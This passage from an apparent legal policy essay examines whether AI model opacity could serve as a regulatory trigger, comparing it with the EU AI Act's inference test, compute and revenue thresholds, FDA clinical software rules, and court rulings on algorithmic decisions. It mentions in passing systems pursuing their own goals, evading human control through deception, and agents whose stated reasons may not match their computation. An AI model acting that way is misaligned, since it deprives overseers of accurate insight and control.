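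A trigger based only on a model's internals would treat these three networks alike, although the case for relying on each is very different. It would also exempt a readable model with no evidence behind it. If a law's purpose is to stop people from acting on unsupported predictions, it should require evidence regardless of the model's internals.

Still, knowledge of the model can help in judging the link, because noticing that a network uses grooming requires some idea of what the network relies on. Sullivan later added in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that researchers have to check that they have correctly identified a model's inferences before comparing them with the world, and that higher stakes call for more transparency. She also never denied that a black box can keep people from understanding the model itself. When people worry about what an agent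 will do next, the model is the phenomenon they need to understand, and evidence about moles or cities is no substitute for knowing how it works.

### Where the line falls

To compare the two kinds of opacity, the table adds a weather simulation and a neglected benefits program to the five test systems. A system counts as essentially opaque here if checking one output by hand, at one operation per second, would take longer than a 40-year career, which is the reading a regulator could most easily apply.

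| System | Learned parameters? | Too long to check by hand? | Unknown meanings inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | No | No | No |
| Credit scorecard | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program | No | Yes | No |
| Weather simulation | No | Yes | Few |
| Spam filter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old benefits program | No | No | Some |

The hand-checking test agrees with the division between learned and written systems in three of the seven cases, and representational opacity agrees in five. Seven chosen examples prove little by themselves, but the pattern makes sense because programmers usually decide what a variable stands for before writing it into a program, whereas training only has to reduce the error.

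The credit scorecard is an exception because anyone who knows some statistics can read its learned parameters. If the parameter for missed payments is 0.7, each further missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default, other things being equal. This is why computer scientists treat logistic regression as a model of transparency. Facchini and Termine object that transparency depends on one's purpose, since a biologist asking how mutations cause a disease may learn as little from a simple decision tree as from a deep network. Their objection is fair, but a lender's developers do understand how the scorecard reaches its result. A trigger based on representational opacity would leave the scorecard out, which counts in its favour if the aim is to catch systems whose developers don't understand them.

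People can understand the scorecard only because they can understand its inputs. Suppose the lender replaced income and missed payments with 300 numbers that a neural network had computed from each applicant's bank transactions. The formula would be the same, but nobody would know what any of the x's meant. A regulator would have to examine where the inputs came from as well as the formula.

The old benefits program is the opposite case. Suppose officials wrote it in 1985 and programmers patched it for 40 years. A flag called K4 changes some payments, one line subtracts 3 from a total every April, and everyone who knew why has retired. The current maintainers don't know what parts of the program stand for. Herrera and Calderón would call much of this accidental opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as poor documentation. Nobody has ever known what hidden unit 31 stands for, but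 somebody probably once knew what these parts of the program stood for, so the maintainers can look for old regulations and memos or ask someone who has retired.

Even that contrast isn't perfect. Creel discusses kludges, which are patches that programmers add to climate models to make them run, without any theoretical reason. A kludge may have no lost meaning to recover. She also describes genetic programming, in which a computer mutates and recombines pieces of code and keeps the versions that perform best. The result can be long, unintuitive code that no human designed, even if it contains no learned weights.

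The opacity trigger defined here applies only to systems with learned parameters, so it would exclude both the old program and the evolved code. Excluding the old program is defensible if its maintainers can recover what its authors meant. Excluding the evolved code is harder to defend, because its developers may understand it as poorly as a neural network's developers understand the network.

Representational opacity is therefore the better way to separate learned systems from written ones, though the division isn't exact. It applies to any system whose internal states have no known meaning, which includes most large networks and a few written programs. A regulator using it also wouldn't have to prove that nobody could ever understand a system. But a legislature would still need to set a threshold. If the developers of the spam filter labeled 30 of its 50 hidden units, the legislature would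 have to decide whether the filter still counted as opaque.

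## What do existing laws use to decide which AI systems they cover?

Most legislatures that regulate AI begin by defining it. Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that they shouldn't, because no definition of the term meets the six standards lawyers expect. A definition should not cover cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose (over-inclusiveness) or miss cases that do (under-inclusiveness). It should be precise enough to settle whether a case falls under it, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

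Some of these requirements have legal force. The European Union (EU) may not go further than its objectives require, so an over-inclusive definition could put an EU law at risk. American courts can strike down a statute if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Schuett treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice.

Definitions of AI do badly on the most important requirements. If AI means systems that can achieve goals, the law covers game-playing programs that threaten nobody, but not a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goal because it can't reliably recognise pedestrians. If AI means machines that do things that require intelligence in humans, judges have to decide what intelligence is.

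Schuett advises lawmakers to define what causes the risk rather than "AI". The cause may be a technical approach (how developers made the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do). Each of these is more precise than "AI", but none is enough alone. A law aimed at machines that can physically move things would treat an industrial robot and a vending machine alike. He therefore recommends combining them. For example, a law could cover facial recognition systems that are used for police work and built with supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

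Opacity doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because it depends partly on what particular people know. Schuett considered a survey of risk factors that included interpretability, but he set its categories aside, mainly because they were made for a purpose other than legal definition. Only the learned-parameters version of an opacity trigger is clearly a technical approach by his definition. He considers such approaches easy to check but both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and the same would apply to this version.

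### The EU's test: the capability to infer

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that runs on machines, has some autonomy and explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its inputs how to produce a result, such as a prediction, text, advice or a decision. It may also adapt after deployment. Ordinary software can meet most of these conditions, so the definition distinguishes AI from other software almost entirely by inference. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists machine learning and reasoning from human-encoded knowledge as the two families of techniques that make inference possible. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

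The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated 29 July, explain how it reads this test. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. The guidelines cover expert systems, which apply rules supplied by specialists. The Commission's example is an early generation of medical diagnosis programs, whose rules a doctor could read. The guidelines exclude a chess program that uses minimax search and a hand-written scoring formula, which they class as a "classical heuristic". They also exclude systems that use linear or logistic regression to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, because the Commission considers that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". The Commission treats use "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that a system does only such processing.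 Very simple predictors are also excluded, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

An opacity test would cover different systems from the EU test. The EU test covers expert systems, whose rules developers can read. It may exclude a neural network inside a weather simulation, since one of the Commission's examples of an excluded system is a physics-based forecast that uses machine learning to approximate the behaviour of clouds. The programmers of such a simulation know which numbers represent pressure and humidity, but they may not know what the states of the cloud network represent.

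The guidelines are also hard to apply consistently. The Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, but minimax is a search method. It counts medical expert systems as AI in one passage and mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another, without explaining the difference.

In February, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group, criticised an earlier version of the Commission's guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The July text kept the passages it had criticised. ICCL argues that the exclusion of regression covers only its use in improving optimisation. It says the law should apply when a public body uses logistic regression to decide who receives assistance, because the body is using a model to make decisions about people. ICCL also argues that the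 guidelines contradict Recital 12. The recital describes inference as going beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe systems that can infer without going beyond it.

ICCL calls the appeal to long use "bizarre", arguing that a method's age should be irrelevant. Age has some bearing on whether a system needs oversight, since a long record gives people evidence of how often a method fails. But the definition depends on whether the system infers, and a method's age is no evidence of that.

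Weitzel thinks the whole test is incoherent. Inference appears in 31% of the legal definitions he surveyed, and none of them defines it. A thermometer derives a temperature from the expansion of mercury, and a sundial derives the hour from the angle of the sun, so both seem to infer. He argues that requiring more than basic data processing doesn't help either. Alan Turing showed that a machine able only to read, write and move along a paper tape could carry out any computation, so a language model also does only basic data processing, in large amounts. This last argument seems hasty. It shows that nobody can distinguish AI by the elementary operations a computer performs, but recital 12 also refers to deriving models from data, which concerns how the program was made. Weitzel's suggestion to focus on how a system learns is close to that part of the recital.

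Weitzel raises a different worry about the word "objectives". An earlier definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covered only systems with "human-defined objectives", so a system that had begun to pursue its own goals would have fallen outside a law meant to restrain it. Weitzel believes that the newer wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", has the same defect, because he takes an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective implies. The Commission reads the phrase more broadly, so that implicit objectives include goals that people can deduce only from a system's behaviour, and may arise from the training data. On that reading, the Act does cover a misaligned system.

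### Five levels of inference

Logistic regression matters to this dispute because banks use it to score borrowers, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) tried to make the question easier to answer by grading inference on a scale, based on how far data, rather than people, determine the rule that turns inputs into outputs.

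At level 0, people fix the whole rule. At level 1, people choose the form of the rule and data set the numbers in it. For example, a developer might decide to use a curve of the form

h(x) = ax² + bx + c

and let a computer find the a, b and c that best fit the records. At level 2, data also select among structures that people have listed in advance, as when a program tries out 20 possible inputs and keeps the six that predict best. At level 3, data build the structure itself. The result may be explicit, like a decision tree whose branches an algorithm has chosen, or implicit, as in a method that classifies each new case by the most similar old ones. At level 4, data also determine the features in which the system represents its inputs. Deep neural networks and large language models are the standard examples.

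Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that level 0 is not AI under the Act and that levels 3 and 4 are. The Commission's remarks on regression may exclude level 1, but one could equally argue that it counts as AI because fitting a curve to data derives a model from data. Level 2 is also uncertain. The Act's history doesn't settle the matter, since a compromise draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique but the final text names no particular method.

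They tested the scale by building two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, an algorithm divided each input, such as monthly income, into the bands that best separated people who defaulted from people who didn't, and another routine picked which inputs to keep. For the second, the researchers drew the bands and chose the inputs themselves, using statistics as a guide. Logistic regression then set the weights in both.

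The two cards were very similar. A borrower with one earlier payment that was 30 to 59 days late gets −13 points on the first card and −14 on the second. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cards scored 0.8517 and 0.8502. But Poretschkin and Naeven grade a system by the most data-driven step in its development, which puts the first card at level 3 and the second at level 1. The AI Act might therefore apply to one and not the other.

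A scale of opacity would put those two cards together, since a loan officer could read either of them. It would often rank other systems differently from the inference scale too. On the inference scale, a small decision tree is at level 3, although anyone can follow it. A regression with 10,000 inputs is only at level 1, although it would be much harder to understand. The old benefits program whose authors have retired is at level 0, although its maintainers can't explain parts of it. The spam filter and the agent are both at level 4, although the agent has millions of times as many parameters.

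As developers learn more about how a system works, it becomes less opaque to them, but its level stays the same because the level depends on how they built it.

Still, the scale could help a legislature that wanted an opacity trigger. In the learned-parameters version, the line falls between levels 0 and 1. Representational opacity mostly begins at level 4, where training creates internal features that nobody has labelled. A law that applied from level 4 upwards would use the way a system was developed as a proxy for not knowing what its internal states mean, and an inspector could check the method from the developer's records. The law would cover the spam filter, and it would still cover a network after researchers had fully explained it.

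The table places the five test systems on the scale and under the tests that current laws use.

| System | Inference level | AI under the EU guidelines? | High-risk use in the EU? | Over 10²⁶ training operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Credit scorecard | 1 | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Chess program | 0 | No | No | No |
| Spam filter | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent | 4 | Yes | Depends on the task | Probably |

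Poretschkin and Naeven designed the scale for systems built from data, but the chess program fits level 0 because people wrote its search and set all its weights. The scorecard fits level 1 only if people chose its inputs.

### Area of use

Meeting the EU's definition of AI has few consequences by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the AI Act. For example, its guidelines use spam detection to illustrate machine learning, but filtering spam is not a high-risk use.

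The heavier duties depend mainly on the area of use. The Act lists sensitive decisions, such as who gets credit and who qualifies for public assistance. Weitzel notes that it also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need certification, including toys, lifts and medical devices. It bans some uses outright, such as tracking emotions at work, with an exception for health and safety. The rationale is that the seriousness of a mistake depends on how it affects people, and a wrong answer does more harm in a benefits office than in a chess game.

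Because the Act combines the two tests, a sensitive use is not enough to bring a system under it. The benefits rule decides whether a family receives money, but it falls outside the Act because officials wrote every condition. A family wrongly denied benefits is harmed just as much when the program is readable. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) suggest that legislatures can often prohibit a harm directly without defining AI, since discrimination, unsafe products and deception are all older than AI.

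Deciding coverage by use works less well for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their uses in advance. The same agent could book a holiday and screen job applicants.

### Training compute

Some laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may contest this. California's frontier model law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

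A rough formula shows what these numbers mean. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold after about 24 trillion tokens and California's after about 240 trillion. A model with a trillion parameters, if it used all of them for every token, would reach California's after about 17 trillion. One pass of the spam filter through its 10,000 messages takes about 3 billion operations, or 3 × 10⁹, so it will never come near either threshold.

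Compute is a proxy for capability. Adams and colleagues explain that nobody had a reliable way to predict when models would develop dangerous abilities, but early research suggested that abilities grow with compute. Compute is also practical because a developer can estimate it before training and read it from its records afterwards. Weitzel agrees that quantitative thresholds give developers the clearest rule. In Schuett's terms, compute does well on precision and practicability.

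A training-compute threshold does worse on flexibility. Weitzel points out that OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, gained much of its ability from computation done after the user enters a prompt, which such a threshold doesn't count. Adams and colleagues add that a small model may fall below the threshold even if its developer "distilled" it from a large one by training it to imitate the large one's outputs. SB 53 closes one gap by counting later rounds of training. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The California Department of Technology must also review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

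Training compute probably also correlates with opacity, because models trained with more compute tend to have more parameters. But a compute threshold would apply regardless of how well the developer understood the model.

### Revenue and the American state laws

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses both training compute and revenue as triggers. A company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The revenue test is meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he wanted to reach only "a small number of well-resourced companies". Adams and colleagues point out that a small organisation may also build a dangerous model.

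New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The governor signed it that December and negotiated a replacement text, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new text replaces the spending test with California's revenue test. Both states' laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, according to ML Strategies, a consulting firm.

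The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that all frontier developers must then publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that only large ones must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Registration opened in November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

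The Act mentions learned parameters but does not use them to decide which systems it covers, so whether a developer can explain them makes no difference to whether the law applies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". The term matters for incidents: if somebody steals or tampers with the weights and a person is hurt as a result, that counts as a critical safety incident.

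Some New York legislators already want to change the trigger again. A bill from late October 2026, which its sponsors call RAISE Act 2.0, would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) explains that a well-funded company may have little revenue because it has no product yet. A spending threshold can cover such a company, but spending thresholds go out of date too. Weitzel recalls that in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill covering models that cost at least $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within four months of its passage the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled several of the best and, by the company's own account, cost about $5.5 million to train.

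Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan congressional draft from June 2026, also uses the $500 million revenue test, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Capability and autonomy

Instead of using compute as a proxy for what a model can do, a law could test its capabilities directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order came close to this. It defined "dual-use foundation models" by their performance, or the performance they could easily reach after modification, at tasks that threaten national security, such as helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could design a weapon counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse. But officials can establish a capability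 only by testing for it, usually after training, and the order's reporting rules used compute thresholds instead. Adams and colleagues give these as 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The next administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The EU combines the two approaches. It presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also assess a model's capabilities with benchmarks and other tools, consider how many people use it, and update the criteria. Weitzel likes the flexibility but doubts that any regulator can keep up with the technology.

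The rationale for a trigger based on autonomy is simpler. If a system's output takes effect without a person's involvement, nobody can catch a mistake in time. The autonomy requirement in the AI Act's definition excludes very few systems. The Commission treats a system as autonomous even if a person has to supply every input, provided the system produces the output by itself. Both the benefits rule and a pocket calculator would pass that test, which is why Poretschkin and Naeven give autonomy only a secondary role.

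Other rules set a stricter test for autonomy. Schuett cites the EU's data protection regulation, which has special provisions for decisions that involve no human and have legal or similarly significant effects. He also cites engineers' six standard levels of driving automation, which American and European policymakers have adopted. These tests depend on how people are involved in a particular use of a system. The agent would be highly autonomous if it sent its messages unsupervised and much less so if its user approved each one, even though its parameters and its developers' understanding of them would be the same.

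## Where has opacity already been used or proposed as a legal test?

A few narrow rules depend on whether someone understands the system. They differ in whose understanding counts and in what happens when it is missing. Under other rules, training compute, revenue or area of use can determine a system's legal status regardless of who understands it.

### Software a clinician can check

The clearest example in force comes from American medicine. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) recounts that the software industry pressed Congress for clarification while the FDA was planning a broad programme to regulate medical software. Congress responded in 2016 with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which removes five categories of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One category is programs that give recommendations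 to health professionals.

Diagnostic or treatment software remains a device under FDA oversight unless it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. And its purpose must be to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them. Because of this last condition, software can come under FDA oversight if a professional can't check it.

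In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, the FDA explains how it reads the review condition. It recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language which inputs the program uses, what general method it follows, what data they relied on and how the program performed in clinical studies. The program should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA wants this information however complex the software is, even if it is proprietary.

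One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the clinician has enough time to consider its suggestions. It still fails the review condition because the clinician can't tell which facts the program takes from the patient's record, whether its results would hold for other groups of patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

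The example doesn't depend on whether the developers understand the learned parameters. They could fix the first two problems with better labelling, without changing any parameters. The influential variables may be harder to supply, because the developers of a deep network would have to work them out after training.

A program can also fail the test without being hard to understand. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression by analysing a database of clinical studies fails because the clinician can't see the full studies or find out which ones best match the patient. Software for time-critical decisions fails too, because the FDA considers that clinicians in a hurry are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the software's suggestions and are more inclined to over-rely on them. A sepsis alarm would therefore stay under oversight even if its rule were a single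 line that any doctor could read.

An FDA draft from 2019 came closer to a test of opacity, though it combined opacity with the seriousness of the illness, much as Tutt combined opacity with danger. According to a summary on JD Supra, the software that the agency intended to regulate actively included a machine-learning algorithm "for which the logic and inputs are not explained" that identified diabetic patients at risk of heart problems after surgery. An unexplained algorithm for non-serious conditions would also have counted as a device, according to AGG's *A Very Fine Line*, but the FDA would not have enforced the rules against it. *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes a passage under which machine learning could avoid being classed as a device if developers explained its logic and inputs to the clinician.

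The review condition probably decides few cases involving AI, because software that analyses medical images is a device no matter how well the radiologist understands it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices had marketing authorisation by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology.

### Self-learning algorithms in French public decisions

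In 2018 a group of French senators challenged a data protection law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that self-learning algorithms could revise the rules they applied, so officials would no longer know which rules had produced a decision.

In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld a provision allowing public bodies to base decisions solely on an algorithm, because of the safeguards around it. The public body must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, describe how it works. If secrecy prevents that description, the algorithm can't be the sole basis of a decision. People must be able to appeal, and officials who hear the appeal can't rely on the algorithm alone. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as health or political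 opinions.

The court then required the body responsible for the processing to have enough command of the algorithm, and of how it changes, to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules can't be the sole basis of a decision unless that body controls and validates the revisions.

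The duty to explain and the limit on self-revision cover different systems. Suppose a benefits office refits the dozen numbers in a scorecard every night. Under the limit on self-revision, the office couldn't let the new numbers decide claims alone until an official had approved them, even though anyone could read them. That limit wouldn't cover a large network with fixed parameters, because the network doesn't revise its rules. The duty to explain might, because the office probably couldn't say in detail why the network had refused a particular claim. An office that still used the old benefits program might also struggle to meet the duty if none of its staff knew why the program subtracted 3 every April.

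The test here is whether the public body understands the model. If a ministry bought a model from a company whose engineers understood it perfectly, the ministry would still need enough of that knowledge to explain its decisions. Otherwise, the model could advise an official but not decide alone.

### Passenger screening in the European Union

An EU directive requires airlines to send booking records to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases, or with "pre-determined" criteria for picking out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review every match before the unit passes it on. This review matters because the automated stage wrongly flags a fairly substantial number of people.

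In June 2022, in a case brought by the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. That part of the judgment concerns control over the criteria, so it would apply even to a system everyone could understand.

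The Court also argued from opacity that, because of the way AI works, it "might be impossible to understand" why a program had flagged someone. The official's review could then become pointless, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the result in court, for example as discriminatory. An official must be able to judge whether a particular match is sound, and a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work in enough detail to decide whether to go to court. However, the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure.

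It is unclear how much machine learning the judgment excludes. Rotenberg (2022) reads it as prohibiting machine-learning techniques, which typically rely on statistical inferences about people, while a post on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope debatable. The wording of the ban doesn't clearly cover a network that developers train on data about past passengers and then freeze, because such a network can't change its own criteria. But officials would find its matches just as hard to explain as those of a network that keeps learning. The directive also requires the unit to set the criteria itself, keep them specific and review them regularly, and the Court of Justice adds that they must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour. Officials could hardly show that they had met these requirements if they couldn't state the criteria. Rotenberg's reading therefore seems right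 for opaque networks, but probably not for a learned model as readable as the credit scorecard.

### Secret programs in American courts

Sometimes a court can't assess a program because a company keeps it secret. In *State v. Loomis*, as Rost recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method behind COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court still let judges consult the COMPAS score, but it required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from making the score the deciding factor in a sentence. Rost points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS if the company gave them access.

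Disclosure has worked in a similar case. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, people found problems with the software's accuracy, and the office eventually stopped using it.

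### Liability on a sliding scale

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) is more concerned with what developers themselves can't understand. He argues that machine-learning algorithms can be black boxes "even to their creators" because deep networks spread each decision across thousands of artificial neurons, and methods such as support vector machines find patterns in spaces with too many dimensions for people to picture. He distinguishes weak from strong black boxes by how much they limit what people can understand.

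He is concerned that American law relies heavily on intent and causation, which courts usually establish from evidence about what people did, knew and expected. In a market manipulation case, for example, a claimant may have to show that the accused meant to influence prices. Suppose a firm tells a trading network to make money, and the network learns to move the market by placing and cancelling orders. If nobody at the firm planned or foresaw this, there may be no human intent to find.

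Bathaee rejects two simpler solutions. Legislators could require a certain degree of transparency, but he thinks the cost of compliance would deter start-ups. He compares it to opening a bank, which can take a year or more and needs permission from at least two regulators. Such a rule would also effectively ban any techniques that can't be made transparent. Legislators could instead impose strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it was not at fault. Strict liability is usually meant to encourage precautions, but he argues that people can't take sensible precautions against effects they can't foresee.

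He prefers to adjust the tests for intent and causation. When AI only contributes to a decision that people control, he thinks existing law should still work to some extent. When AI acts autonomously, he thinks liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it.

Liability doesn't need a cut-off as a trigger does, because a court can weigh a system's transparency alongside other facts. But a court usually considers liability after someone has been hurt, and oversight is meant to begin earlier. Bathaee's objections to transparency rules apply only partly to an opacity trigger, which wouldn't ban opaque models but could deter start-ups if the oversight was as demanding as bank licensing.

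### Readable models where they work as well

Rudin would ban black-box models for decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. At a minimum, she would apply this rule to bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions. She would exempt models that are 100% accurate and results that people can easily check.

The rule depends on Rudin's empirical claim that, for many important decisions, a model that fits on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning. These decisions use tabular data, the kind found in a spreadsheet, to predict uncertain outcomes such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. Rudin accepts that very complex models do better with raw data such as images, speech and text.

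Her main example is 2HELPS2B, a score her laboratory developed with neurologists to estimate a critically ill patient's risk of seizure. A neurologist reads certain features from measurements of the patient's brain, adds up the points for them and looks up the risk in a table. A learning algorithm produced the score from patient data, so it has learned parameters, but neurologists can easily follow it. She also cites a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults. The organisers didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it. Newer algorithms have produced models that fit on an index card and match deep learning on the same data.

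Rudin opposes the compromise of using a black box and explaining it afterwards. Tools such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to show which variables a model used, but she distrusts them because their explanations often misrepresent how the model works. If she is right, the developers of the mammogram program couldn't rely on such tools for the influential variables that the FDA wants clinicians to see.

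Rudin's rule would have the most effect where people can easily avoid opacity and the least on the most capable models. The credit scorecard would pass, but a bank that used a neural network to approve home loans would have to switch to a scorecard if one did as well. The rule wouldn't cover the spam filter, which doesn't make high-stakes decisions. It would rarely restrict the agent, because no scorecard can do the agent's work, although a court couldn't use the agent to decide bail if a simple score predicted reoffending equally well.

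A regulator would also have to define "equally accurate". If two models are each right about 80% of the time on a test of 2,000 cases, each figure has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, so a half-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. Somebody also has to look for the readable alternative. If the law gives that job to the regulator, a developer can keep using a black box until the regulator finds an alternative.

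### Containing opaque models

In *Policy and Society*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell propose that policymakers contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe designs. They argue that nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit deep-learning systems against regulations. They would keep the expert-agency model, which has worked for aviation and nuclear power. They expect effective governance to need consolidated authority, licensing, mandatory disclosures about training data and models, formal verification of behaviour and the ability to intervene quickly.

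Opacity is a good part of their reason for oversight, but the contrast between opaque and provably safe systems would be hard to turn into a trigger, because a system can be both. Engineers might prove that a small neural network never opens a valve beyond a set limit without knowing what any of its hidden units represent. A readable system can also be unsafe, as was the module that destroyed the Ariane rocket. A legislature that wanted to reward provable safety would have to ask for a proof rather than ask whether anyone understands the system.

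### Objections from markets and minds

A US Senate roadmap suggested that opacity may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. Responding in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball doubts that people will ever fully explain neural networks. He compares them to markets and biological evolution, which he calls emergent orders because they develop without a central organiser. Training keeps what works, whether or not people can understand it. He also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that some processes cannot be predicted without doing all the computation involved. If Wolfram is right, Ball thinks, there may be a trade-off between a network's power and its interpretability. He expects networks to become fairly predictable, but thinks rules that require perfect explainability "are unlikely to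 age well".

This is a good argument against requiring an explanation for every output, but a much weaker one against a trigger, which requires no explanations. If networks stay inscrutable, an opacity trigger will keep covering them. The problem is that it would cover nearly every large network, and a regulator could get much the same result by asking whether a system contains a large network.

Governments regulate stock exchanges even though nobody can fully explain share prices, so Ball's comparisons don't show that governments should leave networks alone either. Irreducibility also isn't unique to learned systems. People wrote the equations in a weather simulation, but forecasters may still have to run it to find out what it predicts. Rudin's results also count against a general trade-off between power and interpretability. Besides her index-card models, she describes ProtoPNet, a network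 that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of typical birds of each species. Her examples don't settle whether the trade-off holds for language models, so Ball may be right about those.

The double standard suspected by Zerilli and colleagues is relevant to these rules too, since a judge can't describe the neural activity behind a ruling. But Bathaee points out that people leave other kinds of evidence. Lawyers can cross-examine them, read their emails and draw on common knowledge about how people behave, for example by treating witness intimidation as a sign of guilt. He thinks a black box can't communicate its reasons in the same way. This difference has narrowed since 2018 because an agent built on a language model can answer questions and keep logs, though its stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its actions.

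Gilad Abiri suggests a less demanding standard in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He accepts that people don't need a mechanical explanation of every output. An institution could publish stable principles for what its system should and shouldn't do, give short, plain reasons for serious decisions, and offer people a review. These measures would make AI more like a well-run public office, but they wouldn't help a developer predict what a model will do in a new situation.

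The comparison with people can also support oversight. Nobody can read the minds of pilots or surgeons, and governments require them to pass examinations and hold licences.

### Whose understanding counts

| Rule or proposal | Whose understanding? | Of what? | What follows if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical software rule | The clinician's | The basis of a recommendation | The software remains a regulated device |
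| French decision | The public body's, so that it can inform the person affected | How the algorithm handled that person's case | The algorithm can't decide alone |
| EU passenger judgment | Officials' and passengers' | Why the program flagged someone, and how it works | Authorities can't use self-learning systems for this screening |
| *Loomis* | The court's | How the score works | Judges can't treat the score as determinative |
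| Bathaee | Creators' and users' | How the AI reaches its decisions | Courts adjust the tests for liability |
| Rudin | The people who use the model | The model's reasoning | A ban, if an equally accurate readable model exists |
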